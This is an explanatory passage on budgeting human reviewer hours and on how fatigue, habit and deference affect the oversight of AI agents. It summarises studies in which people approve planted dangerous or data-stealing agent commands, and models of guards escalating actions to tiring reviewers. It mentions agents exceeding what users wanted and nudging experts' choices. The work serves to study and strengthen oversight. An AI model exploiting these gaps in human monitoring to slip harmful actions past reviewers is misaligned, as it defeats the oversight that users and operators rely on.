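Most people count a full-time year as 2,080 hours, or 52 weeks of 40 hours. The US government counts 2,087, because a calendar year is a day or two longer than 52 weeks. *Computing Hourly Rates of Pay Using the 2,087-Hour Divisor*, a fact sheet from the federal personnel office (OPM), derives this figure from the calendar's 28-year cycle, which usually has four years with 262 working days, 17 with 261 and seven with 260. At eight hours a day, the average is 2,087.14 hours a year. For a team of eight reviewers, using 2,087 instead of 2,080 adds less than five hours a month to the total.

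The 2,087 paid hours include leave and public holidays. The official figure without them is 1,776, which comes from Circular A-76, a set of rules for deciding whether federal employees or contractors should do a piece of government work. In it, OMB, the White House budget office, tells agencies to divide the hours a job needs by 1,776 to get the number of full-time staff. The other 311 paid hours, or 15%, are non-productive. For intermittent workers the divisor is 2,007, so the deduction depends heavily on the terms of employment.

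The Social Security Administration's *Workpower Analysis* (1996), a manual page on staffing for benefit claim decisions, gives an example. It starts from 2,080 hours and deducts 155.7 for annual leave, 75 for sick leave, 68 for holidays and 4.8 for administrative leave, which leaves 1,776.5 hours.

The two agencies reach almost the same number but differ on what it excludes. According to OMB, the 1,776 hours already exclude training, so a planner who uses the figure shouldn't deduct training again. The Social Security example reaches 1,776.5 by deducting only leave. If a company's reviewers took that much leave and also spent two weeks a year on courses, they would have fewer than 1,700 hours left. It is safer to use the team's own leave and training records, and to use 1,776 only until they are available. The National Center for State Courts' *Workload Assessment for Virginia Judges* similarly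 allows 214 working days a year, which would be 1,712 hours at eight hours a day.

With the federal figure, eight reviewers have 8 × 1,776 ÷ 12 = 1,184 hours at work in an average month.

### Meetings, handovers and interruptions

Reviewers do many things at work besides reading cases. They attend meetings and calibration sessions, where several people judge the same cases and compare their standards. At the end of a shift, they explain unfinished cases to whoever takes over. They also load context, which means learning enough about a project to judge what an agent did in it. The estimate of supply subtracts time spent loading context only when that context serves many cases, as with the night's incident notes read at the start of a shift.

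The closest measurements come from software developers and radiologists. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP estimated how they spend a normal week. On average, meetings took 17%, writing code 29%, debugging 14% and running tests 10%. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 developers at Microsoft about their previous five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12%, coding 11% and code review 5%. The Microsoft percentages accompany a box plot and are probably medians, which needn't add up to 100, so subtracting them from a week doesn't reliably show how much time is left. Both studies rely on people's memory of their own time. Still, if meetings take 12% to 17% of the week, 20% is a reasonable guess for a review team's meetings, calibration and handovers combined.

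Many organisations have no dedicated reviewers and rely on developers who review alongside their own work. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, the median participant reported 6 to 10 hours of reviewing a week. At that rate, and assuming about 44 working weeks a year, the invented company would need 25 to 41 developers to supply its 910 hours. It would probably need more, because the reported hours probably include interruptions. The survey reached people who had recently commented on a code change, so developers in general may review less. Of those who answered, 28% said that reviewing affected their other responsibilities at least half the time.

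Some review never appears in a plan. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), 55% of the 299 people who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Handling it took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week, or 4% of a forty-hour week.

People may work only slightly longer when there is more to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 43, while the number of days with any recorded activity rose from 14 to 15. Activity far outside a person's usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. Extra days explain at most about a fifth of the growth in output, so developers must have produced most of it by getting more done each day. The day counts can't show whether those days got longer.

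Radiologists are a better comparison for full-time reviewers, since most of their job is to examine one case after another and reach a verdict. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two studies in which observers recorded how radiologists spent their time. They spent 66.7% of it performing and interpreting scans, about 11% talking to technologists, doctors and patients, 9.1% on personal time and 5.5% choosing how to carry out scans. One study followed 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals, and the other followed a single trainee specialist. Both were short and were weighted towards teaching hospitals, so Langlotz also tried a version of his model in which interpretation took 80% of radiologists' time.

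Other estimates are lower. A study cited in *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* found that on-call radiologists spend about 37% of their time on tasks other than interpreting images. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations* gives an upper end of 50% for time spent on such tasks and switching between them.

Switching matters because an interruption delays the work by more than its own length. Two workflow studies found that radiologists are interrupted once every 4 to 12 minutes in regular hours, which would mean two to six interruptions in a 24-minute case. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* reports an experiment in which interrupted radiologists took significantly longer to finish a scan. Eye-tracking showed that this was because they had trouble remembering which parts of the image they had already searched. Someone reading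 a long agent transcript could easily lose their place in the same way. A log of phone calls would include the time spent on the call but not the time spent re-reading afterwards.

### Two formulas for breaks and delays

Industrial engineers deal with short breaks and delays through a personal, fatigue and delay allowance. They first establish the "normal time" for a task, which is how long it takes at an ordinary pace without interruption. They then enlarge it to a "standard time" that a worker can keep up through a shift. Two formulas are in use:

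standard time = normal time × (1 + A)

standard time = normal time ÷ (1 − A)

An allowance A of 15% multiplies the normal time by 1.15 if A is a share of normal time, or by about 1.18 (1/0.85) if A is a share of total time including the allowance. A 24-minute reading becomes 27.6 minutes under the first definition and 28.2 minutes under the second.

Each formula is correct for a different meaning of A. If reviewers rest for nine minutes after every 60 minutes of work, A is a share of the work, and the planner should multiply the work hours by 1.15. If they lose nine minutes of every 60 on the clock, A is a share of the shift. Each hour of the shift then contains only 51 minutes of work, so each hour of work requires 60 ÷ 51, or about 1.18, hours of the shift. Adding only 15% to the work hours in this second case gives the plan too few hours, for the same reason that adding the harvesters'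 28% delay to 100 hours of work did.

The U.S. Department of Labor warns against this common mistake in *Fact Sheet #39D* (2008), which explains how to set piece rates for workers with disabilities whom employers may legally pay less than the minimum wage. The rate has to allow at least nine minutes an hour for personal time, fatigue and delay. Some employers multiply the normal time by 1.15 and believe they have complied, but that factor allows less than eight minutes an hour, so the department requires a factor of 1.1765.

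The gap between the two factors is A² ÷ (1 − A), where A is the allowance. With a 15% allowance, the gap is under three percentage points, small enough to go unnoticed. With a 37% allowance, it is about 22 points, and allowances that large occur in heavy work.

In *The Eight-Hour Workday*, Kaitz and Miller (1991) argued that no industrial worker can be productive for a whole shift, because much of what interrupts the work is outside the worker's control. People get tired and need breaks. Workers in one trade have to wait for those in another, the foreman needs to talk to them, and at shift changes they assemble for a roll call and write reports for the people taking over. Their example, from the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, where they worked, is an electrician fixing a 40-pound piece of equipment to a wall in a ship's machinery space.

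| Allowance | Share of the shift |
|---|---|
| Personal time, aboard ship | 14% |
| Fatigue | 15.45% |
| Helping another trade | 2% |
| Roll calls and cleaning up | 6% |
| Total | 37.45% |

The percentages are shares of the shift, so Kaitz and Miller add them up and calculate a multiplier of 100 ÷ (100 − 37.45) = 1.60. This turns a normal time of 0.75 hours into a standard time of 1.2 hours. Adding 37.45% to the normal time would have given only 1.03 hours. An eight-hour shift therefore contains about five hours of this electrician's work.

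Most of the fatigue allowance is for conditions unrelated to desk work, including 5% for wearing a filter mask, 3.45% for lifting, 2% for standing, 2% for poor light and 1% for noise. Another 2% is for the full attention the job requires. For a reviewer at a desk, a planner might keep that 2%, the 2% for helping others and the 9% that the Defense Department allowed for personal time indoors. The total would be 13%, close to the 15% in the running example. This is only a rough check, because the department's tables were written for manual trades and a fatigue allowance covers people working more slowly, whereas tired reviewers may also miss more.

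Kaitz and Miller warn against using one general factor for all operations, since welding inside a tank needs a much larger allowance than welding on an open wall. They also exclude delays that workers could have avoided, such as social calls and late starts. This makes sense for a standard, which sets out how long a job should take. A planner forecasting next month's supply should include these delays, because they also reduce the time available for review.

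### The running example completed

For the invented company, the calculation runs as follows.

Paid hours: 8 × 40 × 52 ÷ 12 = 1,387

After leave and training: 8 × 1,776 ÷ 12 = 1,184

After 20% for meetings, calibration and handovers: 1,184 × 0.80 = 947

After 15% for short breaks and delays: 947 × 0.85 = 805

The 1,776 figure comes from an official source, but the 20% and the 15% are assumptions. On those assumptions, a team that seemed to have a third of its time to spare is 105 hours (about 12%) short of the 910 it needs.

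Here the 15% is a share of the time left after meetings. Kaitz and Miller's percentages are all shares of the whole shift. Under that convention, the planner would subtract 20% and 15% together and get 1,184 × 0.65 = 770 hours, about 35 fewer a month than under the convention used here. To supply 910 pure hours, the company needs 910 ÷ (0.80 × 0.85) = 1,338 hours at work, or slightly more than nine reviewers. Adding 35% to 910 gives 1,229, which is 109 hours too few.

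Under these two assumptions, reviewers spend 68% of their working hours on pure review, very close to Langlotz's average for radiologists. The match may be a coincidence, so it's worth applying the other radiology figures to the same 1,184 hours.

| Share of working time spent on cases | Pure hours a month | Compared with 910 |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, Langlotz's alternative | 947 | 37 over |
| 68%, the running example | 805 | 105 short |
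| 66.7%, Langlotz's average | 790 | 120 short |
| 63%, radiologists on call | 746 | 164 short |
| 50%, the lowest estimate | 592 | 318 short |

The team has enough time only if the share is at least 77%. Most of these figures fall well below that, so a shortage is likely, but it could range from a few days of one person's time to the work of several people.

### How coordination grows with the team

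The 20% for meetings, calibration and handovers may rise if the team gets bigger, because each reviewer has more colleagues to communicate with. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a software project's cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to communicate, as they can when reaping wheat or picking cotton.

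In other work, adding people also takes time for training and communication. Training time rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication time can rise faster. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from eight to sixteen raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120.

Brooks gives the example of a job estimated at 12 man-months, which three people should finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work then remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two do two man-months of work that month, which leaves seven for five people to do in the last month. Dividing the work again and testing the result also take more time, so the project finishes as late as it would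 have without the new people. This reasoning leads to Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and his numbers illustrate an argument from experience rather than report measurements.

Independent review avoids most of this problem. If each reviewer can judge a case alone, twice as many reviewers will reach about twice as many verdicts. Training still takes time. If one of the company's eight reviewers spent a month teaching a ninth, supply that month would fall from 805 hours to about 704, and it would reach 906 only once both were reading cases. Adding reviewers also does little to shorten a single reading. Eight people cannot finish a two-hour case in fifteen minutes, because each would need to know what the others had read.

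Reviewers have to spend time coordinating again if they share standards. Suppose the company wants similar requests to get similar answers, so reviewers write down each new kind of ruling and everyone else reads it. If each of the eight reviewers records five rulings a month and each ruling takes three minutes to read, the team spends 8 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 840 minutes, or 14 hours, a month reading them. Sixteen reviewers would spend 60 hours, which is still less than four hours each. But if the rulings were difficult enough to need 20 minutes, sixteen reviewers would spend 400 hours a month, or 25 hours each.

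Total reading time grows this quickly because the number of rulings and the number of readers both double. This is likely when a company hires reviewers because its agents are producing more cases. If it hires them to get through the same cases faster, the number of new rulings should stay about the same, and reading time will rise only in proportion to the staff. Having one person turn the rulings into a short rulebook would also help, since reviewers could consult it instead of following every colleague's decisions. The time that person spends on the rulebook must be subtracted from the team's supply of review hours.

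The cases may also depend on each other. One developer interviewed for *Level Up!* described a team with several open pull requests that relied on one another, so nobody could tell what accepting any one of them would do. If different reviewers take those pull requests, they have to talk to each other, however clear the rulebook is.

### Measuring the factors without counting breaks twice

A team can use activity sampling to replace the assumed 20% and 15% with its own figures. An observer, or a prompt on the reviewer's screen, records what each person is doing at fixed or random moments. If 12% of the records show someone in a meeting, meetings take about 12% of the time. Kaitz and Miller considered the method as accurate as continuous timing, and it disturbs the work less. IUFRO's nomenclature describes a stratified version that divides the study into periods with different sampling rates.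 A company with only one or two people on its night shift could use this to sample them more often.

The number of observations depends on the precision required. To estimate a productive share of around 68% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, the standard formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 930

Eight reviewers who each get ten prompts a day would provide that many observations in 12 working days. A real study should run longer, because observations of one person on the same morning tend to be similar, and two or three weeks could miss a monthly calibration meeting or a long software failure. Three percentage points equal about 36 hours a month for this team, so greater precision would make little difference to a shortfall of 105 hours.

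It's safer to ask reviewers what they are doing at random times than at fixed ones. Meetings often start on the hour, so prompts sent then would overstate the time spent in meetings. Reviewers may also ignore prompts while they are on a break or concentrating on a difficult case. Discarding the unanswered prompts would then distort the result, so it's better to find out afterwards what the person was doing.

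The alternative is a diary, such as the one 395 of Virginia's 425 judges kept in 2024. For about a month, they recorded all their working time in five-minute steps, including work outside regular hours. They logged time spent on cases by type of case, and used separate categories for training, meetings, travel, leave, and lunch and breaks. For one group of criminal matters, the judges recorded 28,820 minutes over 23 working days. At 214 working days a year, that comes to 268,151 minutes, and dividing by 13,929 cases gives about 19 minutes a case. The National Center for State Courts then subtracts the time for everything else from the judge's year, so that time is not also counted in the minutes per case.

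The National Center for State Courts' *Michigan Trial Courts Judicial Weighted Caseload Study* (2025) used the same method and also surveyed judges on whether they had enough time to do their work well. A time study can't show this, because it records how long people take under their present workload. If reviewers have been hurrying, a budget based on their diaries will require them to keep hurrying. Five-minute steps are also too coarse to record many of the interruptions radiologists face.

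The courts' separate categories help planners avoid counting breaks twice, which is easy to do with review software. Such software often records when a reviewer opened a case and when the verdict came in, so a coffee break in between adds to the recorded review time. If the invented company's times per case came from a log like that, the 910 hours would already include short breaks and delays, and the planner should compare them with the 947 hours available before the 15% deduction. The team would then have 37 hours to spare instead of being 105 hours short. A manager who overlooked this might hire a ninth reviewer unnecessarily.

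Other items can also be counted on both sides. Kaitz and Miller tell analysts to subtract scheduled rest breaks from the fatigue allowance and to include any regular delay in the task time. By the same rule, if a reviewer has to wait for a test to run in every case, the wait belongs in the minutes per case and shouldn't also be subtracted from the shift. If a calibration meeting settles real disputes, its hours may duplicate those already budgeted for adjudication.

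A team can also leave time out of both demand and supply. If reviewers time their pilot cases in a quiet room and then do the real work with colleagues asking questions, neither estimate will include the minutes they spend finding their place again. The team should time its pilot cases under the same conditions as the real reviews, stopping the clock when an interruption begins and restarting it as soon as the reviewer returns to the case.

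## How fatigue changes what an hour of review detects

The invented company's eight reviewers supply 805 pure hours a month, and the budget treats those hours as equal. But tired reviewers may read fewer cases an hour, or they may read just as many and miss more faults. An hour count, even one with a fatigue allowance, accounts only for the slower pace.

Suppose the company has the 800 hours it needs to read all 2,000 escalated cases once, and 100 of those cases are truly bad. Fresh reviewers have a detection rate of 80%, so they catch 80 of them. If tiredness stretches each reading from 24 minutes to 30, the same 800 hours cover only 1,600 cases, of which about 80 are bad, and the reviewers catch 64. If tiredness leaves the pace alone but lowers the detection rate to 64%, they read all 2,000 cases and also catch 64. Any manager would notice the slower team's 400 unread cases at the end of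 the month, but the less attentive team's timesheets and queue look the same as when it was catching 80.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow the command instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two.

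A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

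The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5%. At that level of attention, having the same users check commands after the classifier would have added very little.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. At the same pace, an hour of review late in a session would stop less than a third as many dangerous commands as an early hour, although both count as one hour in the budget.

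A planner who measured people only at the start of their sessions would expect them to catch 17%. If half of the dangerous commands arrive early and half arrive late, the rate is

0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 5% = 11%

so out of 200 dangerous commands people would stop 22 instead of 34. The 13.6% depends on timing in the same way. If the two rates applied to everyone in the study, about 72% of the planted commands must have come early. The same people working longer sessions would have produced a lower average.

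The decline in the detection rate is weaker evidence than the average rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who approve prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the late rate. Long sessions may also have involved different work. Either difference could make the rate fall even if no tester became less careful.

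It is hard to tell which way the test environment biased the results. The testers had none of their own projects at stake, which may have made them careless, but they knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, still accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. He asks for independent confirmation of a different claim, about hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

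The 13.6% figure applies to people who approve commands while trying to get something else done, so it shouldn't be taken as the limit of what a trained reviewer can do. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It adds that handing the decision to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

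### Habit and the form of the question

Even early in their sessions, the testers let through 83% of the dangerous commands. If rest had restored every tester to the early rate, the average share caught would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%, so something other than fatigue must explain most of the misses.

Habit may be one reason that an hour of review comes to detect less. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. A permission prompt concerns one small step, often in the middle of other work, and a user may see dozens or hundreds a day. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, so the user has a reason to read it. The two percentages don't measure detection, though. Most commands are probably safe, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because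 they want something else. The gap suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but we can't tell from it how much more.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer, but they approved the command `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. It looks like a routine request to run one of the project's own scripts, but the script, which the game displayed just above the prompt, included a line that sent data to an outside server. Players missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

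Many of these players had the evidence on their screens but didn't use it. Rest may not help much with that, but a prompt that showed the script's contents instead of its name might. The players also blocked many safe commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of old build files, so a higher detection rate can come with a lot of unnecessary refusals.

Wauters found that players missed fewer threats after the first few commands of a game, then more towards the end. The later rise could be due to fatigue, but Wauters points out that players with a few seconds left may have guessed to fit in extra commands.

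People may also go along with an agent because it sounds convincing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent. On each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Neither option was wrong, so this isn't a rate of missed errors. But it shows that people can defer heavily to an agent on decisions that call for expert judgement, and more rest seems unlikely to change that.

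### Why people miss rare faults

About 34% of the commands in Wauters's game were threats, and the average player caught about two thirds of them. In Anthropic's study each tester saw one planted threat per session, and people caught fewer than one in seven. The players knew they were looking for threats, which must account for some of the difference. Rarity could also account for some of it, through what psychologists call the prevalence effect. Tumours appear in fewer than 1% of screening mammograms, and Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, warn that this rarity could cause radiologists to miss more of them.

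Signal detection theory gives a way to describe what changes. It separates a reviewer's ability to tell bad cases from good ones, written d′, from the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before objecting, called the criterion and written c:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases that the reviewer wrongly flags. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad cases and flags 10% of good ones has a d′ of about 2.1. If that reviewer starts to demand more evidence before flagging a case, but can still tell good cases from bad equally well, the detection rate could drop to 60% and the false alarm rate to about 3%.

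Many dashboards would show this shift as an improvement. If 1% of cases are bad, overall accuracy rises from 90% to about 97% because the reviewer clears more of the good cases, even though they miss twice as many of the bad ones. A team that tracks only overall accuracy could therefore reward reviewers for getting worse at catching bad cases.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which rare targets leave people's d′ unchanged but make them demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner. Chen and Howe tested whether inserting extra images, a form of planted test case, would help. The criterion moved in the first of their two laboratory experiments, but neither experiment produced convincing evidence of a higher d′.

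### Long watches, from radar to breast screening

The idea that attention fades during a long watch comes from the Second World War. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, British radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch the hand of a special clock for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

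Researchers call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Hundreds of later studies examined it, mostly in laboratories, and found the largest declines when events came quickly or when people had to compare each event with one they remembered. The findings influenced workplace rules. British guidance on cervical screening calls for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes, and airports limit baggage screeners to 20 or 30 minutes of continuous viewing.

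Evidence from real work is scarcer and less consistent. Besides the wartime radar report, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only three earlier studies. One found no decline among 16 radar operators who monitored live traffic with simulated aircraft mixed in. Another compared baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes with others who could stop when they chose, up to an hour. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats, although there was some decline when bags came through at a high rate. The third study, of breast screening in Norway, found a small fall in detection.

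The largest test was in English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) reasoned that readers who work through a batch in the same order will be least attentive for the same women, whereas starting one reader from the other end should leave at least one of them fresh for every case. They randomised batches of mammograms from 1,194,147 women at 46 centres to be read in the same order or opposite orders.

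Reading in opposite orders made no detectable difference to how often the two readers found cancer. They found it in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Before the trial, the team had estimated from earlier records that the change might find one extra cancer in every 2,000 women, or 0.05 points. That is above the interval, so a benefit of that size is unlikely. The readers also didn't disagree more often, as they should have if one was catching what the other was too tired to see.

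The trial randomised the order of cases but not how long people worked. A batch typically held mammograms from 35 women, and even 40 women's mammograms take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, which may be too short for much fatigue to build up. The researchers didn't control or record breaks, and 13% of women in the opposite-order group didn't have their mammograms read in that order. In most centres the second reader could see the first reader's verdict, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it.

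The 2024 analysis used the same trial's records to study longer sessions. Many readers worked through several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could track them through up to 200 women's cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Reading that many took most readers over two hours. Over these sessions, the share of women in whom readers detected cancer did not change significantly, and readers got faster and raised fewer alarms.

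| Position since the last break | Mean time per woman | Women recalled for more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.7 seconds | 4.66% |
| 100th woman | 60.6 seconds | 3.69% |
| 200th woman | 55.1 seconds | 3.24% |

At these speeds, an hour covers about 49 women at the start of a session and 65 by the end. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would amount to 28,400 recalls. These figures show neither the slower pace nor the clearly poorer detection expected from tired reviewers.

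Readers chose their own session lengths, so the pattern might have come from differences between readers or between women. Two checks make this less likely. The same changes appeared whichever end of the batch a reader started from, so they did not depend on which women came first. They also appeared in an analysis of only the sessions above a given length, so they weren't just due to fast readers who took few breaks.

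The lack of a significant decline doesn't rule out a modest one. In the English model, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by an estimated 0.998 for each additional five women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that is a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In Norway, where 148 radiologists read mammograms from 610,104 women, the number of cancers detected fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate for 100 cases is a fall of about 4%. The two studies therefore agree better than their conclusions suggest, and both suggest that any effect of fatigue is far smaller than a drop from 17% to 5%. The Norwegian study couldn't count cancers that readers missed, and radiologists there may have put off difficult cases until later.

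Several features of mammography may keep fatigue from reducing detection. The image stays on the screen until the reader has finished, whereas each jump of Mackworth's clock hand was visible only for a moment. Readers set their own pace and choose their own breaks. They also read at least 5,000 cases a year, and their centres review missed cancers every month, so they learn what they have overlooked. A full-time reviewer reading finished agent transcripts could have all of these advantages if the company arranged the feedback. Someone who approves commands while trying to finish a piece of software has few of them, which is a good reason not to apply the same fatigue curve to both jobs.

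### What a break restores

In laboratory studies, breaks have often reduced the vigilance decrement, whether participants or experimenters chose the timing, though some studies found no benefit. One explanation is that attention draws on a limited resource that recovers during rest. The baggage screeners who could choose when to stop reported feeling more engaged but detected no more threats than the others.

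In breast screening, a break seems to have changed readers' criterion for recalling women more than their ability to identify cancer. They recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. By the 200th woman, the rate had fallen to 3.2%. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier single-centre study, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Since cancer detection hardly changed during a session, the extra recalls were mostly false alarms.

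Whether an extra break is worthwhile depends on how much detection it restores. Suppose a team already has more cases than it can read and adds a five-minute break to every hour. It will read 55 minutes' worth of cases instead of 60, so its detection rate has to rise by about 9% (60 ÷ 55) to catch as many bad cases as before. A rate of 60% would have to reach about 65.5%. If a break could return people from the late detection rate in Anthropic's study to the early one, their rate would more than triple, far exceeding the 9% needed. English mammogram readers would probably catch fewer cases overall with the extra break. If a team's allowance for short breaks already includes those five minutes, taking them doesn't reduce its planned reading time.

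### Why reviewing everything can be less safe

*READY or Not* treats h, the share of reviewed cases that people get right, as a constant 0.9. If reviewers tire, h depends on how many cases they receive, so each escalation can affect the verdicts on later ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for an automated guard that scores the risk of each action an AI agent proposes. The guard allows actions with low scores and escalates the rest to a person. That person's reliability is

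r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of cases the person has reviewed so far and C is their capacity. Reliability stays at 100% up to C and then falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th case, 60% of them at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Escalating fewer actions can be safer, as an invented example shows. An agent proposes 100 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 40. The 40 actions the guard scores highest include eight of the dangerous ones. If the guard escalates only those 40, the reviewer catches all eight and two get through. If it escalates all 100 in the order they arrive, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, the reviewer's average reliability is about 68%, and more than three dangerous actions get through. The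 extra 60 reviews give the reviewer a chance to catch the other two dangerous actions but reduce the reviewer's reliability on the rest.

This result depends on the accuracy of the guard's scores and the order of the cases, as well as on the reviewer's fatigue. If the scores were no better than chance, the top 40 would contain only about four dangerous actions, and it would be safer to escalate everything. If the reviewer could read all 100 with the highest scores first, they would catch the eight while fresh and still have some chance with the other two, so full review would catch about 8.9. A team that audits finished work can sort its cases this way, but a team that answers live permission requests mostly has to take them as they come, so escalating too many is a greater danger for that team.

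Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, and varied the share that the guard escalated.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even at the safest rates, people review far more than C cases, since 64% of 125 is 80 and 72% is 90. In this model, a reviewer with a capacity of ten does best with 80 cases, because an exhausted reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, while the guard catches none of those it allows. Reliability begins to fall at C, but a manager who used C as a workload cap would let more dangerous actions through.

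Turan assumed the shape of the curve and simulated the reviewers, so the table contains no measurements of human fatigue. A curve that falls after a fixed number of cases almost guarantees a best rate below 100% whenever the guard's scores are good enough. Turan says the curve would have to come from a study of real people. The assumption that fresh reviewers catch everything is also generous, given that Anthropic's testers caught 17% early on. One person labelled the actions, and when three AI-simulated reviewers labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately on which were risky. The percentages in the table are therefore poor settings for a real guard, though the argument about the effect of extra escalations could still be right.

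### FALCON and the shape of the curve

An earlier model allows for people getting better before they get worse. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, developed FALCON, a system that decides whether an AI classifier or a human expert should judge each image in a long series. Older methods of this kind, known as learning to defer, assumed that the expert was equally accurate all day. In FALCON the expert's accuracy after n cases follows two formulas, one up to a peak at case p and one beyond it:

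warming up: start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ p)²

tiring: floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

Here m is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. In one of the paper's examples, which covers 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at nearly 100% after ten cases, falls to 85% by the 75th and approaches 70%. Only cases the expert judges add to n, so the system can keep the expert fresh for difficult images later in the series. It learns this by trial and error, with a penalty whenever it sends the expert more or less than an agreed share of the work.

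Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four older methods on four sets of images, averaging accuracy over every possible division of the work between AI and expert. FALCON was the most accurate on all four sets, by 0.9 to 3 points. On one set they also varied how quickly the expert tired. FALCON's lead over the best older method was about 2.5 points when the expert stayed accurate throughout, 4.6 with normal fatigue and 4.2 with rapid fatigue. Sharing the work gave better results than leaving it all to either the AI or the person only when the expert tired. This agreement with Turan's result is expected, because both models assume that reviewing more cases eventually makes people less accurate.

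The experts in FALCON were simulated too. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON still beat the other methods when its simulated experts followed that curve. But the much larger English study found only a slight, statistically uncertain decline over the same number of cases. If the curve is that flat, there is little reason under either model to send fewer cases to people. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session, so it can't be used to decide when reviewers should take breaks.

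Both models measure workload in cases, so their curves are hard to transfer between jobs. Mackworth measured time on watch, and Anthropic counted prompts. Fifty permission prompts may fit into part of a working day, but fifty transcripts at 24 minutes each take 20 hours, which would fill almost four days for one of the invented company's reviewers. If that company wants its own curve, it should record both the number of cases and the time since the last break, and use planted test cases to measure detection at different points in the shift.

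## Planning for uneven arrivals and deadlines

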